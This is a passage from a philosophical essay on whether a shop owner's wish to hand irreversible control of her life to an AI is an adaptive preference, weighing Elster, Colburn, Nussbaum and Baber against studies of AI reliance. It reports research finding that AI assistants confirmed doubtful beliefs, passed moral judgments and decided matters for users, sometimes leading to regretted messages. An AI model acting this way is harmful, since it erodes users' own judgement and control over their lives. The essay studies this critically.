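Severe cases were rare. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed people handing over decisions to a severe degree. Authority projection was the rarest warning sign, and in some of the conversations that the model flagged for it, users instead demanded that the AI call them "Master". People with severe reliance asked questions such as whether to shower or eat first, worried about reaching their message limits, and kept coming back after saying that they meant to act on their own. About a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people who had no other support or had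 rejected it. Someone who returns against her own stated intention has not come to prefer her dependence, and many of these people seem to have been in crisis, unlike Dana.

In a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues looked for those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. These included conversations in which the AI confirmed doubtful beliefs, passed moral judgments or made decisions for the user. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what is good for people, or that the ratings "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer".

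The second reading would complicate the case against Dana's wish. If many people have a lasting desire to let someone else decide, she may have had it before she ever used an AI, and two years of reliance may only have given her a way to act on it. The ratings are weak evidence for that reading. They come only from users who chose to rate, and they apply to whole conversations, so they don't show what those users would have thought of a reply that left the decision to them. A person can also be grateful for a ready-made message to a difficult relative without wanting an AI to manage the relationship.

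Some users later wished they had not deferred to the AI. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or family members messages that the AI had written or coached them to write, and many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Across the 1.5 million conversations, 0.018%, or roughly 270, contained signs that someone had acted against their own values on the AI's guidance. In the rated sample, conversations with such signs had much lower approval than average, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of the signs. The researchers could also see only the regrets that people expressed in the same conversation. Someone can regret a message to a former partner within minutes, but Dana might take years to regret giving up her shop, and by then she would already have told the AI to ignore her.

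### Preference inversion

If reliance can remove the regret, people like the English teacher should eventually stop complaining. Margondai and colleagues predict this change, which they call preference inversion. They set three conditions for it: the person prefers to go on delegating, she can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and she discounts or denies the loss. If she can still do the task, or accurately recognises what she has given up, they call her preference rational delegation and see nothing wrong with it.

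This makes preference inversion narrower than dependence that feels like a preference. If Dana says that she can't haggle any more and doesn't miss it, she has recognised the loss, and her wish would count as rational delegation. Her wish is a better candidate for inversion if she insists that she could go back to haggling whenever she liked, but a trial negotiation with the flour merchant shows that she can't.

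Margondai and colleagues present their model as a theory that needs testing, and the evidence so far is fragmentary. METR's developers preferred to delegate, but nobody measured whether they had lost any skill. The undergraduate in South Korea couldn't code unaided and didn't want to learn, but she said so openly and had never had the skill. Many of the dependent young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey could say what they had lost. The board-game players who overrated their unaided ability come closest to the third condition, but they had used an AI for only one session and had probably lost nothing. All this is little evidence that inversion happens, and only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a sample of people who call themselves dependent would miss those who deny it.

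The third condition also combines denying a loss with discounting it, and the two need different evidence. A researcher can test Dana's negotiating skill to show that she is denying a loss. Showing that she discounts one requires a standard for how much the loss ought to matter to her, which no skill test can provide. Dana may say, perhaps correctly, that bargaining was never an important part of her life.

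Margondai and colleagues propose testing the rest of their theory by following matched groups of people with and without AI and having them work unaided from time to time. They predict that a person's unaided performance will hold up for a while and then fall sharply, as she becomes more reluctant to give up the AI's help. Researchers would have to analyse each person separately, because averaging people who decline sharply at different times can show a smooth decline. A straight-line decline in individuals would count against the theory. To detect inversion, researchers would also have to ask people what they thought they could still do.

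### Following the same people over time

A few studies have followed the same people over time, though none was designed for this purpose. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults three times over about 14 months. People with stronger motives for using AI at the second survey, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, reported more difficulty controlling their use a year later. This link was explained mainly by their use of AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties, and less by how often they used it. The study examines whether wanting to use AI predicts later problems, whereas Dana's case raises the reverse question of whether dependence can produce a wish. The study can't answer that question because it measured problematic use only in the last survey, and some people may have had the difficulty all along.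 Those with the strongest motives at the start also tended to have the strongest at the end, which fits the possibility that some people want more from AI to begin with. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale for problematic use. Of the 149 people eligible for the last survey, 35 did not complete it, and they tended to be younger and more impulsive.

In a 2024 experiment, 69 of Suh and colleagues' 114 participants had used a chatbot every day for five weeks, at researchers' request, to talk through stress and personal struggles. A year later, they were not detectably more dependent on AI than the others. A short period of assigned use may therefore do little by itself to create a lasting need.

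Some evidence suggests that people become more deferential to AI within a single task. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who judged news stories with an AI's help. Over four weeks, the language of 14 participants (21%) shifted from self-reliance to accepting the AI's guidance. One of them thought at the start that they were getting better at the task, but by the end described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. This participant had noticed the change, and the remark doesn't suggest a wish to let the chatbot decide anything else.

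In the best experimental test so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and paid them at a rate of $40 a week. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person, partly because some asked friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The drop in loneliness was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. It was larger among people who had had their accounts for longer, but didn't depend on how much time they spent with AI each day.

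Two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by about 0.18 standard deviations each. The autonomy difference was borderline significant, and neither difference had been significant when the break ended. The fourteen-day group also said they were using AI less, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the drop in use did not differ significantly between the groups. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether participants had actually become more competent.

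If people wanted to hand over less control after a two-week break like this one, that would suggest that relying on AI had been sustaining the wish. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants about that wish. They also enrolled only people who would stop using AI for $40 a week, so they probably missed the most attached users. Dana, whose AI runs her budgets and supplier negotiations, would have good reason to refuse even if she were not dependent in any troubling sense, because two weeks of late orders could cost her far more than $80.

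No published study appears to have followed the same people from their first use of AI to a wish to surrender control. Such a study would need to ask people how much authority they wanted to give an AI before they came to rely on it, test their unaided skills over several years, and then ask again. It could then give some of them a break from AI long enough to regain their skills, and check whether they still wanted to surrender control. Nobody asked Dana this question two years ago, so apart from whatever the AI's own records show, the only evidence of how she came to want this arrangement is her memory.

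## Elster's test: how the wish was formed

If Dana's memory is the main evidence of how she came to want the arrangement, we can check it for the process Elster describes. A person wants something she can't have and finds the tension hard to live with, so her wants shift to relieve it without her deciding that they should. In his 1982 essay "Sour grapes", an argument he also published as a chapter of the 1983 book *Sour grapes*, Elster calls adaptation a causal process that takes place "behind my back".

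Several other processes resemble adaptation. Elster imagines someone who fails to get a promotion he coveted. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a mistake about the facts. He may decide that the top job wasn't worth having, which is adaptation. Or he may rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that the lesser job allows. Elster calls this character planning, which means deliberately changing one's desires to fit one's situation. The Stoics and Buddhists recommended it, and Elster doesn't object to it. Dana would be planning her character if she noticed that haggling made her miserable and set out to care less about the last few pence on a sack of flour.

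Elster notes two tendencies that can help tell adaptation from character planning. People who adapt usually belittle what they can't have, while people who plan their character try to think better of what they can have. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their situation requires. Dana's request looks like an overshoot, because she has lost practice at budgets, bargaining and letters but wants to hand over her home life as well. But even without adaptation, someone impressed by the AI's work in three areas might expect it to do well in a fourth.

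Adaptation also differs from precommitment, in which a person deliberately restricts her own options. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Their preference causes the restriction, whereas an adaptive preference is caused by one. Dana's request looks like precommitment, because she is asking to lose the power to take decisions back. But her options had already narrowed over two years without her intending it, so her wish could be an effect of that narrowing as well as a cause of further narrowing. Elster also warns that people who precommit may keep their original preference only because of the restriction. So if Dana were still content five years after signing everything over, that would be weak evidence that she had chosen well.

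The last related case is manipulation, where other people deliberately produce the wants. Elster draws on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in classical antiquity. Subjects often glorified their rulers, which benefited the rulers, but Veyne argued that the subjects did it because constant frustration would have been unbearable. By the same reasoning, an AI company may profit from Dana's dependence without having produced her wish. If the company did set out to produce it, Elster would condemn that outright, without needing a theory of adaptation. Veyne doubted that rulers could instil such attitudes deliberately, but a company may be better able to, because it can test many versions of a product and keep the one its customers find hardest to leave.

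### Would the wish reverse?

Learning is harder to tell apart from adaptation. Elster borrows the economist Amartya Sen's example of a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but might come to prefer it once he lives there. If he has learned what city life is like, sending him back to the farm won't by itself restore his old preference, but if he has only got used to the city, it will. So Elster treats reversibility as the mark of adaptation, though not as its definition, because addiction can also change preferences permanently, and people can lose a learned preference for reasons other than learning more.

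Dana still owns the shop, but she has at least partly lost the option of running it well. Her own choices removed that option, and practice might restore it. On Elster's account, choosing each handover doesn't show that her wish is voluntary, because she never chose to lose the skill and may not have noticed it going. But because she chose the handovers, she can reverse them to test her wish. The fox would need a ladder to test his, whereas Dana could spend three months dealing with the flour merchant and doing her own books. If she recovered her old standard and no longer wanted to surrender control, her wish had probably depended on the loss of skill. If she still wanted to, the wish more likely came from something she had learned.

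The test can go wrong in both directions. Suppose the AI stopped working for a week. Dana would face a pile of tasks she can only do badly, and would probably want the AI back more than ever. Her wish would survive the test and look like the result of learning, even if the loss of skill had caused it. For the test to work, she has to regain the skill as well as the work. But three months of bargaining might also teach her to enjoy it as she never had before, so the wish could vanish even though it had not been adaptive. Elster also saw a drawback in making people try everything. He thought someone who grew up spending every second year in the countryside would choose between town and country with better information, but would have less substance as a person. A shop owner could fairly raise the same objection if she had to take back her business every other year to prove that her preferences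 were sound.

Dana might also be less content after the three months. Elster accepts this possibility, and his main example is the Industrial Revolution, which may have raised people's hopes faster than their means of satisfying them. Even if it left them more frustrated, he argues, it could have been a change for the better, because their wants were no longer adapted to a narrow life. He denies that the smallest loss of welfare must outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. But his argument concerned how much weight a society should give to preferences when choosing between policies. It doesn't follow that anyone may refuse an adult's request about her own shop, even if her preference is plainly adaptive.

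### Free to do otherwise

Elster's second mark comes from a puzzle about freedom. If being free means being able to do whatever one wants, people could become freer just by wanting less, and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin found that unacceptable. Elster's answer is to count only a person's autonomous wants. He admits he has no general test for these, but thinks he can rule out one kind of non-autonomous want. If I want to do something, and know that I am free to do it and free not to do it, then "my want cannot be shaped by necessity". Elster says other disreputable processes may still have shaped the want, but adaptation did not.

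Whether Dana passes depends on how formal freedom relates to real ability, a question Elster sets aside by taking a rough notion of being free for granted. She seems to pass easily, since she knows she is free to hand the shop over or keep it. The law lets her run it, and she could physically do so, though perhaps badly enough to lose it. But if "free to" means able to run it well enough to make a living, she may not be free to at the moment.

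The stricter reading fits Elster's purpose better. Someone with a real alternative has no painful gap between what she wants and what she can get, so she is under no pressure to adapt her wants, whereas someone who would go bankrupt if she tried the alternative is. But on this reading, many ordinary wants also fail Elster's condition. Most people can't play the violin well, for example, and there is nothing suspicious about their not wanting to. Meeting the condition therefore shows that adaptation didn't produce the want, but someone who fails it may or may not have adapted.

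Besides running the shop alone, Dana has the option of carrying on as she does now, with the AI doing most of the work and her approving it. She knows she can do that, so necessity does not seem to explain her wish to give up the approval step for good. But this holds only if she can still judge what she approves. If she can no longer tell a good supply contract from a bad one, she has already lost real control, and it would be natural for her to think she would lose nothing by giving up the approval step too.

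Elster offers two weaker kinds of evidence. One is that a person who wants many things she can't have is probably not trimming her wants to fit her options in general. If Dana still longs for a second shop that she can't afford, that counts slightly in her favour. The other is a condition on rankings, which he proposes "quite tentatively". Let P₁ stand for what a person strictly prefers when she has one set of options, and P₂ for what she strictly prefers after the set has changed. If her preferences are autonomous, there should be no two things x and y for which

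$$x\,P_1\,y \quad\text{and}\quad y\,P_2\,x$$

If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries before he gave up on the grapes, he shouldn't prefer strawberries to raspberries afterwards. Giving up an option may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it shouldn't reverse a preference.

Suppose that two years ago Dana would have preferred an arrangement she could cancel to one she couldn't, and that her preference has since flipped. Her loss of skill might explain why she no longer cares whether she can cancel, but not why she would rather be unable to. She may still have a good reason. Learning can also reverse a ranking, and so can a wish to precommit, if knowing that she could take the shop back would keep her awake at night. The flip is therefore a reason to ask her about the clause, and her answer matters more than the flip.

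### Covert influence

Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation threatens autonomy, but thinks Elster never explains why. Elster treats autonomy as whatever is left after removing the wants that bad processes have produced, which can't explain what makes those processes bad. Colburn also argues that Elster finds no stable line between adaptation and character planning. Having causes can't be what sets adaptation apart, because planning has causes too. Being unconscious can't be either, because people seldom decide to want food or sleep. The difference also can't be that planners act on desires about their own desires, because such a desire can itself be the suspect one. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and also wants to be rid of that want.

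Colburn's repair uses the idea of covert influence, a cause of a preference that works only while the person is unaware of it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advert during a film, and people come out wanting ice cream. They suppose they want it because it is delicious. Someone who finds out about the advert may think of other reasons to have an ice cream, or may come to see the desire as an alien craving. Either way, the advert alone no longer explains a preference she sincerely holds. The fox is in the same position, because he can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them. A cause that a person simply hasn't thought about is different, because it could go on working after she became aware of it.

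This lets us examine Dana's wish without retraining her. Someone could tell her that she has probably got worse at bargaining since she stopped, and that this may be why she wants to give it up altogether. If she agrees and says she doesn't want to spend months relearning the skill, the cause was at most unnoticed. If she can keep the wish only by believing that her skill hasn't changed, the influence was covert. Losing a skill is not covert in itself, so many people who rely heavily on AI would pass Colburn's test even though their lack of skill explains what they want.

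People quickly find new reasons once someone has exposed the old one. Dana may say that she would want the arrangement anyway, for the sake of her evenings, and neither she nor the AI can easily tell whether she had that reason all along. Colburn claims only that a person's judgement must be free of covert influence to be independent, and leaves open whether that is enough. He also allows that someone who has failed to change her own desires might openly ask an expert to change them by means she can't detect. If Dana had asked the AI two years ago to wean her off worrying about the business, the result could count as character planning even though she never saw how the AI did it.

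### Perhaps she has learned that the AI is better

The strongest objection to this suspicion is that Dana may have found out that the AI runs a shop better than she does. Elster would respect that, because he thinks ethics requires attention to preferences people have learned from experience. He also thinks someone who knows both sides of a question should count for more than someone who knows only one. Dana ran the shop herself and then for two years with an AI, and her critics may have done neither.

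As AI improves, wishes like Dana's will more often be sensible. METR has found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is growing quickly. In March 2025 the best models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and later models manage longer ones. METR tested software work, not shopkeeping, but a budget or a comparison of suppliers' prices can also be checked. Dana is probably right that the AI does these better than she does. The AI has also improved greatly since she began using it, which could explain much of the change in her wish. A change for that reason doesn't make a preference adaptive, any more than a commuter's switch to the train does when a new line opens.

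But learning and adaptation can happen together. Dana has been comparing the AI with herself, and she may have been getting worse while it got better. If so, she is right that it outperforms her, but part of what she has learned is that her own skills have declined. Elster's contrast between the labourer who learns and the one who gets used to things doesn't cover someone whose accurate belief is partly a result of losing the alternative.

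Her experience also doesn't cover everything she is asking for. She has seen how the AI handles budgets, suppliers and letters, but she has only lived under AI decisions that she could reverse. Its success with flour prices is little guide to whether she should keep the slow but loyal assistant. Elster suggested letting people try new alternatives "without definite commitment", and Dana could do this by having the AI decide everything for a year while she kept the power to cancel. The speed of AI progress is another reason to keep that power, since next year's AI may be much better than this year's, and learning that AI is good at running shops is a poor reason to bind herself to one arrangement forever.

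### Whether adaptation is the problem

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic. Dana's case shows why his view is appealing. She may misjudge how much skill she has left, the company may have deceived her, or she may be giving up something too valuable to lose. Each of these faults would be just as bad in a wish that had nothing to do with lost options. If none of them is present, it is hard to say what is wrong with her wish. On this view, an AI assessing Dana's wish should look for those faults and ignore whether she has adapted.

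Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defends one kind of adaptation as wise. He calls it Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and defines it as giving up a desire because keeping it, in one's situation, doesn't make for happiness. Desires that one can't fulfil bring disappointment and anxiety, can be unpleasant simply to have, and compete with desires that one could fulfil. Unlike Elster, Breakey thinks this kind of adaptation can be good even if it is largely unconscious. For him, the fox's mistake was to believe without evidence that the grapes were sour, when it could have simply stopped wanting them.

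Breakey also argues that a preference with a bad history can deserve respect. He imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game, and taking it away would harm her. This is a good reason not to dismiss Dana's wish because of its origin. But Amy can quit tennis whenever she likes, whereas Dana is asking for an arrangement she couldn't leave. Breakey's case for giving up a desire is also strongest when the desire is hopeless or very burdensome to pursue, and Dana could probably run her shop again after some practice. How wise it would be for her to give up that desire depends on how much practice she would need.

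*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), a reply to Dorsey in the journal *Utilitas*, accepts that many adaptive preferences are harmless but finds a specific error of reasoning in some of them. It separates a person's view of the features of her options from her overall verdict on what to do. The fact that an option is out of reach can properly affect the verdict, but it is no reason to change her view of the features or of how much each one matters. Suppose a car buyer with a long commute ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior, and then finds that he can't get the efficient car. He may sensibly buy the elegant one, but he has no reason to decide that interiors matter more than fuel efficiency, because his commute is just as long as before.

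Dorsey could accept all of this and still say that the fault lies in the bad reasoning, not the adaptation. That seems right, but losing an option makes people more likely to make this particular error, so there is reason to check for it when a preference is adaptive. For an AI dealing with Dana, her loss of skill would be a reason to ask how she reached her conclusion, but not by itself a reason to discount it. This use of the idea is more modest than Elster's and easier to defend.

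### Three Danas

Three different women could make Dana's request in the same calm words. One of them knows that she used to be good at bargaining, has let the skill go, and could probably get it back by the spring, but she says she would rather have her evenings. She still thinks that running a business is a fine thing to do, so she hasn't changed her view of it to suit her situation. She can name the cause of her wish and still have the wish, so the cause isn't hidden from her. If she did relearn the work, she would probably hand it over again. Her wish to delegate is about as sound as a wish can be. But she could have her evenings under an arrangement she could cancel, so she needs a separate reason for wanting no way back, such as the worry that she would keep meddling.

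Another Dana, who now says that making decisions never mattered to her, is closest to the fox. Suppose the AI still has her messages from its first months, when she spent a week arguing about which oven to buy and overruled it twice on the staff rota. Nothing in her life has changed that would make her own judgement less important to her, except that she has stopped using it. A Dana who had adapted in Breakey's benign way would say that deciding doesn't matter to her any more. The word "never" is suspicious, and her wish may depend on her not noticing that her claim is false. If she can no longer do the work, she also comes close to Margondai and colleagues' preference inversion. Yet the old messages show only that she fought over decisions, not that she valued making them. She may have discovered that what she took for pride in her business was mostly anxiety. That would be learning, and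 a few months back in charge would test it better than an argument about the messages.

The Dana who can't picture coping alone, by contrast, may still have the same view of what matters, but her belief about what she can do has changed. Elster distinguishes mistakes about one's situation from adaptation, although he allows that people's wants may adapt to their situation as they see it. If she could in fact manage alone, she fails his condition that a person must know she is free to do otherwise. Breakey describes something similar as learned helplessness, in which people stop acting on what they want after finding that nothing they do improves their situation. But learned helplessness comes from trying and failing, and this Dana may not have tried to manage alone for two years.

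Her belief is also the easiest to check. She could place next month's flour order herself, with the AI helping only if she asked. If it went well and she still wanted to surrender control, fear would be less likely to explain her wish. If it went badly, she would at least know how much practice she needed. Either way, it would be worth asking her what she is afraid of. She may mainly want to be sure she'll never have to manage without the AI, and giving up the power to dismiss it would do nothing to guarantee that.

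## Nussbaum's test: what the wish gives up

The Dana who knows she has let her bargaining skill go, and would rather have her evenings, did well on the checks that Elster and Colburn suggest, but she could still be giving up something too important to lose. Martha Nussbaum's theory can detect this because it judges a preference mainly by what the person wants and less by how she came to want it. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum asks which preferences a country should rely on in choosing its basic political principles, and much of her evidence comes from poor women in India. Dana is comfortably off and is asking one AI for a service, so the theory will probably fit her imperfectly.

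### Why better information may not be enough

Vasanti, one of the women Nussbaum writes about, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but that women who depend on men have to put up with such things. It had not occurred to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him and now helps other women report their husbands to the police. A government that had taken her earlier acceptance at face value would have seen no reason to help her.

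Economists who want to respect people's preferences usually deal with such cases by counting only informed preferences. John Harsanyi proposed counting what a person would prefer if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Nussbaum thinks this last condition brings our own values into the test. Vasanti's fear of her husband and of destitution seems an obviously bad state in which to choose, but we are making a value judgment if we require people to be free from fear and from traditional hierarchy, and to have a sense of their own worth.

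Nussbaum makes the same point using films as an example. SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, showed its members films of women like themselves doing new and daring things, and the viewers gained the confidence to try them. Other films could teach women to hide at home or to expect abuse. Both kinds change what women want by showing them something new. Nussbaum argues that we count only the first change as progress because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good, and she doubts that we could distinguish the two changes with a purely formal rule.

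The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out. He wanted people to reflect on the facts, without evaluative language or anyone's authority, until their irrational desires faded. He gives the example of a wealthy man who grew up fatherless during the Depression and still eats stale bread to save money for his old age. Brandt calls the man's desire exaggerated, but Nussbaum replies that we can't say so without some view of how much it makes sense to care about money. Dana's wish raises the same difficulty, because even if an AI told her everything researchers know about deskilling, she would still have to decide how much a free evening is worth compared with a say in her own business.

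Nussbaum also thinks Elster's account condemns too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave up that ambition when she found it was out of reach. She was never free to be a leading singer, so her change of mind fails Elster's condition, but it did her no harm. Elster's own examples include people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that he needs an account of what people have a right to in order to explain why their case is worse than hers.

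Nussbaum lists central capabilities, which are opportunities in ten areas of life that she thinks any just society must secure for everyone. They include health, bodily integrity and play. In her view, a society choosing its basic principles should give no weight to a habitual preference for going without one of these capabilities, but should count an equally habitual preference for having it. Vasanti's acceptance of the beatings therefore gets no weight in that choice, however she came to accept them.

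### A capability and its use

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not the person uses it. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) uses Amartya Sen's example of a person who is fasting and a person who is starving. Both go without food, but the person who is fasting could eat. Nussbaum calls the use of a capability a functioning, and thinks governments should secure adults' capabilities and let each adult decide which ones to use.

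A capability depends on both the person and her surroundings. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes it as "the combination of internal formation with external possibility". Someone who has learned to think critically about politics lacks the full capability if her government bans criticism, as does someone who is free to criticise but never learned how. Nussbaum adds that people can lose the internal part if they have no opportunity to use it, which is close to deskilling.

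Two items on the list matter most for Dana. Practical reason is being able to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to plan one's own life. Control over one's environment includes political abilities, such as being able to vote and speak freely, and material ones, such as being able to hold property and seek work on equal terms with others. Nussbaum gave property a more prominent place after seeing how much it mattered to women in India. She thinks owning property helps people bargain and develop a sense of self.

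For the past two years Dana has been like the person who is fasting. She has let the AI bargain for her but could have taken the job back, so she has kept the control she wasn't using. If she never ran the shop again but still could, only her functioning would have changed. Under the arrangement she now wants, she could not take back any control. She would still own the shop and keep its profits, but she could not decide what to sell, whom to employ or how to spend the money. She could still think about how she wanted to live, but could do little about it.

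An irreversible choice doesn't always destroy a capability. People who put a house into a trust they can't revoke still control the rest of their lives. Dana's request, however, covers every decision in the business and at home. Nussbaum thinks nearly everyone who uses her approach would prohibit slavery, even by voluntary contract. But she accepts that reasonable people disagree about whether adults may do other things that seem to destroy their capabilities, such as selling organs, taking hard drugs and playing dangerous sports. Dana's arrangement would take away less than slavery does but more than most dangerous sports do, so under Nussbaum's theory it is clearer what Dana would lose than whether she may choose to lose it.

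A power to cancel is also not enough if, after ten years, Dana can no longer tell whether the AI is running the shop well. She would have the external opportunity to cancel but not the internal ability to judge when she should, so she could cancel only at random or in a panic. Nussbaum allows a surrogate to exercise some capabilities for a person with a severe cognitive disability, but only if that person can't develop enough ability to choose for themselves. Dana probably could with some practice, so the AI probably wouldn't qualify as her surrogate.

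### Sorting Dana's skills

Dana doesn't need to keep every skill in order to judge how the AI is doing. By the criterion of Sharma and colleagues, she needs the ones that let her see her situation accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Her skills divide roughly as follows:

| Skill | What it was for | If she loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the month's takings | Getting a total that any software can produce | Harmless, like no longer being able to navigate by the stars |
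| Haggling over the price of flour | Paying less | Harmless while the AI does it well |
| Deciding how hard to press a supplier | Treating people as she thinks they deserve | Disempowering |
| Reading the accounts | Seeing whether the shop is in trouble | Disempowering unless she has another reliable way to see it |
| Writing to her staff | Telling them what she means | Disempowering if she can't spot a letter she wouldn't stand behind |
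| Deciding whether to keep the slow but loyal assistant | Working out what she owes him | Disempowering |

The second and third rows often describe the same phone call. Dana may have bargained gently with a miller who gave her credit in a bad year. An AI that bargains only on price will get her cheaper flour but treat him in a way she would dislike. She may not find out. She could prevent this by telling the AI about the miller, if she still notices such things.

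Reading the accounts is the skill I would least want Dana to lose, because it would show her when something else had gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls both a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. They think this creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly, and they note that medicine responds with ethical training and rules about patients' autonomy. An AI that runs Dana's shop and writes the only reports she sees is in a similar position. An outside accountant who checked the books once a year could reduce the risk without her having to relearn bookkeeping.

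The home decisions in Dana's request are probably riskier to hand over than the flour. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found that about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development. These figures describe what people asked for and received and don't measure lost skill, but they fit the idea that the danger lies in handing over decisions that depend on a person's values.

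This criterion and Nussbaum's can give different results, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes and Nussbaum looks at opportunities. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who cares about a forest and has an AI write a public comment on plans to clear it. If the comment misrepresents her view, she is disempowered by their definition. In Nussbaum's terms she has lost no capability, because she could have written the comment herself. If Dana surrenders everything and the AI then decides each matter exactly as she would have wished, she is not disempowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition, but Nussbaum would say that she had lost control over her life. To approve the irreversible arrangement by outcomes alone, Dana would have to know that the AI's decisions will keep matching her values for decades, including values she doesn't hold yet.

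### People who don't want to go back

Nussbaum does give desire a supporting role in justifying her list of capabilities. Women who have learned to read, obtained clean water or learned to stand up to domestic violence are pleased with the change and would not reverse it. She takes this as a sign that they have learned something, in Elster's sense, rather than merely got used to new circumstances. It also reassures her that a society built around these capabilities would be stable.

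Heavy users of AI don't want to go back either. Some developers in a METR study withheld tasks from it to avoid doing them without AI. If not wanting to go back counts in favour of literacy, it seems it should also count in favour of relying on AI.

The AI has given Dana real opportunities, including free evenings, which leave time for play, an item on Nussbaum's list. It may also let some people run a shop who otherwise couldn't. Their reluctance to lose it is some evidence that access to AI is valuable. But people can be just as reluctant to lose something they have merely got used to. Nussbaum remarks that privileged people who are used to being pampered may feel unusually discontented when the person who pampered them is gone. She also raises the objection that any political scheme could use this argument to justify itself "by pointing to desires that it has itself formed". An AI company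 could defend its product the same way, by pointing to its customers' attachment to it.

Nussbaum replies that people's desires are not entirely a product of their circumstances. Culture can dull the desires for food, health, security and the use of reason, but can't remove them completely, and she bases her list mainly on an independent argument about what a life worthy of human dignity requires. Defenders of reliance can't yet use the first part of this reply, because few people have used AI long enough to show whether wanting it is a lasting part of human nature. So we need another way to tell whether AI users are like the women who learned to read or like the people who miss being pampered.

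The two groups differ in what they would be going back to. A woman who has learned to read can still do everything she did before, so when she refuses to give up reading, she is comparing two lives she could lead. If Dana has lost her skill, she is comparing life with the AI to a worse version of her old working life, so we would learn more from her reluctance, as from her wish under Elster's test, once she had regained the skill. A bookkeeper who can do the accounts well by hand but still refuses to give up her software is in much the same position as the woman who can read.

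It also matters what people are refusing to give up. Nussbaum discusses Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted having stopped wearing the veil. When a political lobby asked her to support compulsory veiling, she strongly opposed it. She wanted to return to the practice herself, but not to take the choice away from other women. A heavy AI user who never wants to do her own accounts again is likewise talking about a functioning, meaning what she actually does. She hasn't said that she would give up the power to take the accounts back. METR's developers also wanted to keep a tool that they directed. The comparison is imperfect, because compulsory veiling would have bound other women, while Dana wants to bind only herself. Still, AI users' reluctance to give up AI so far supports having its help, but gives almost no support to giving up the right to dismiss it.

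The evidence could also favour Dana. Scandinavian colleagues persuaded Nussbaum to add living with animals and nature to her list, but some South Asian participants thought it unimportant. People seem to adapt to life with or without nature, and Nussbaum admits that this should make us less confident that it belongs on the list. Suppose many shop owners took back their businesses, regained their skills, and were about as content as when the AI ran the shop. Running one's own shop would then look more like access to nature than like literacy, and Dana would be giving up less than her critics suppose by leaving hers to the AI. This would not show that she could do without a say in the rest of her life.

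### Making the best of bad options

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks Nussbaum has misread the women in her examples. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, given adequate information. A person can therefore prefer something she never thinks about or longs for. On this view the fox preferred the grapes all along, because he would have jumped for them if he could have reached them.

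According to Baber, Vasanti most preferred a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, then no home at all. She believed, with good reason, that the first was unavailable, because custom was against her family taking her back. When they did take her back, she went. Her preferences had not changed, but she had lacked a better option and the knowledge that it existed. Baber contrasts her with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, who grew attached to the robbers. One begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with them. The hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance, so their preferences had changed, but Baber thinks such cases are rare.

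Dana's ranking may be much like Vasanti's, with far less at stake. Perhaps she would most like to have her evenings free and still have the final say. If she assumes that having the final say means answering the AI's questions all evening, she will ask for her second choice, free evenings with no say. The AI could offer to handle everything, report once a month and let her cancel. If she accepted at once, she never preferred giving up control to keeping it, and nobody would need to call her preferences deformed. Baber makes a similar trade when she turns down extra teaching because she would rather have her free time than more money.

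If Dana turned that offer down because she actively wanted no way back, she would be more like the hostages. Baber has less reason to object to her choice than Nussbaum does, because Baber holds that only the satisfaction of preferences is valuable in itself, and that autonomy and self-determination are valuable only when they help to satisfy them. On this view, if an informed Dana would choose surrender over everything else, surrender is better for her.

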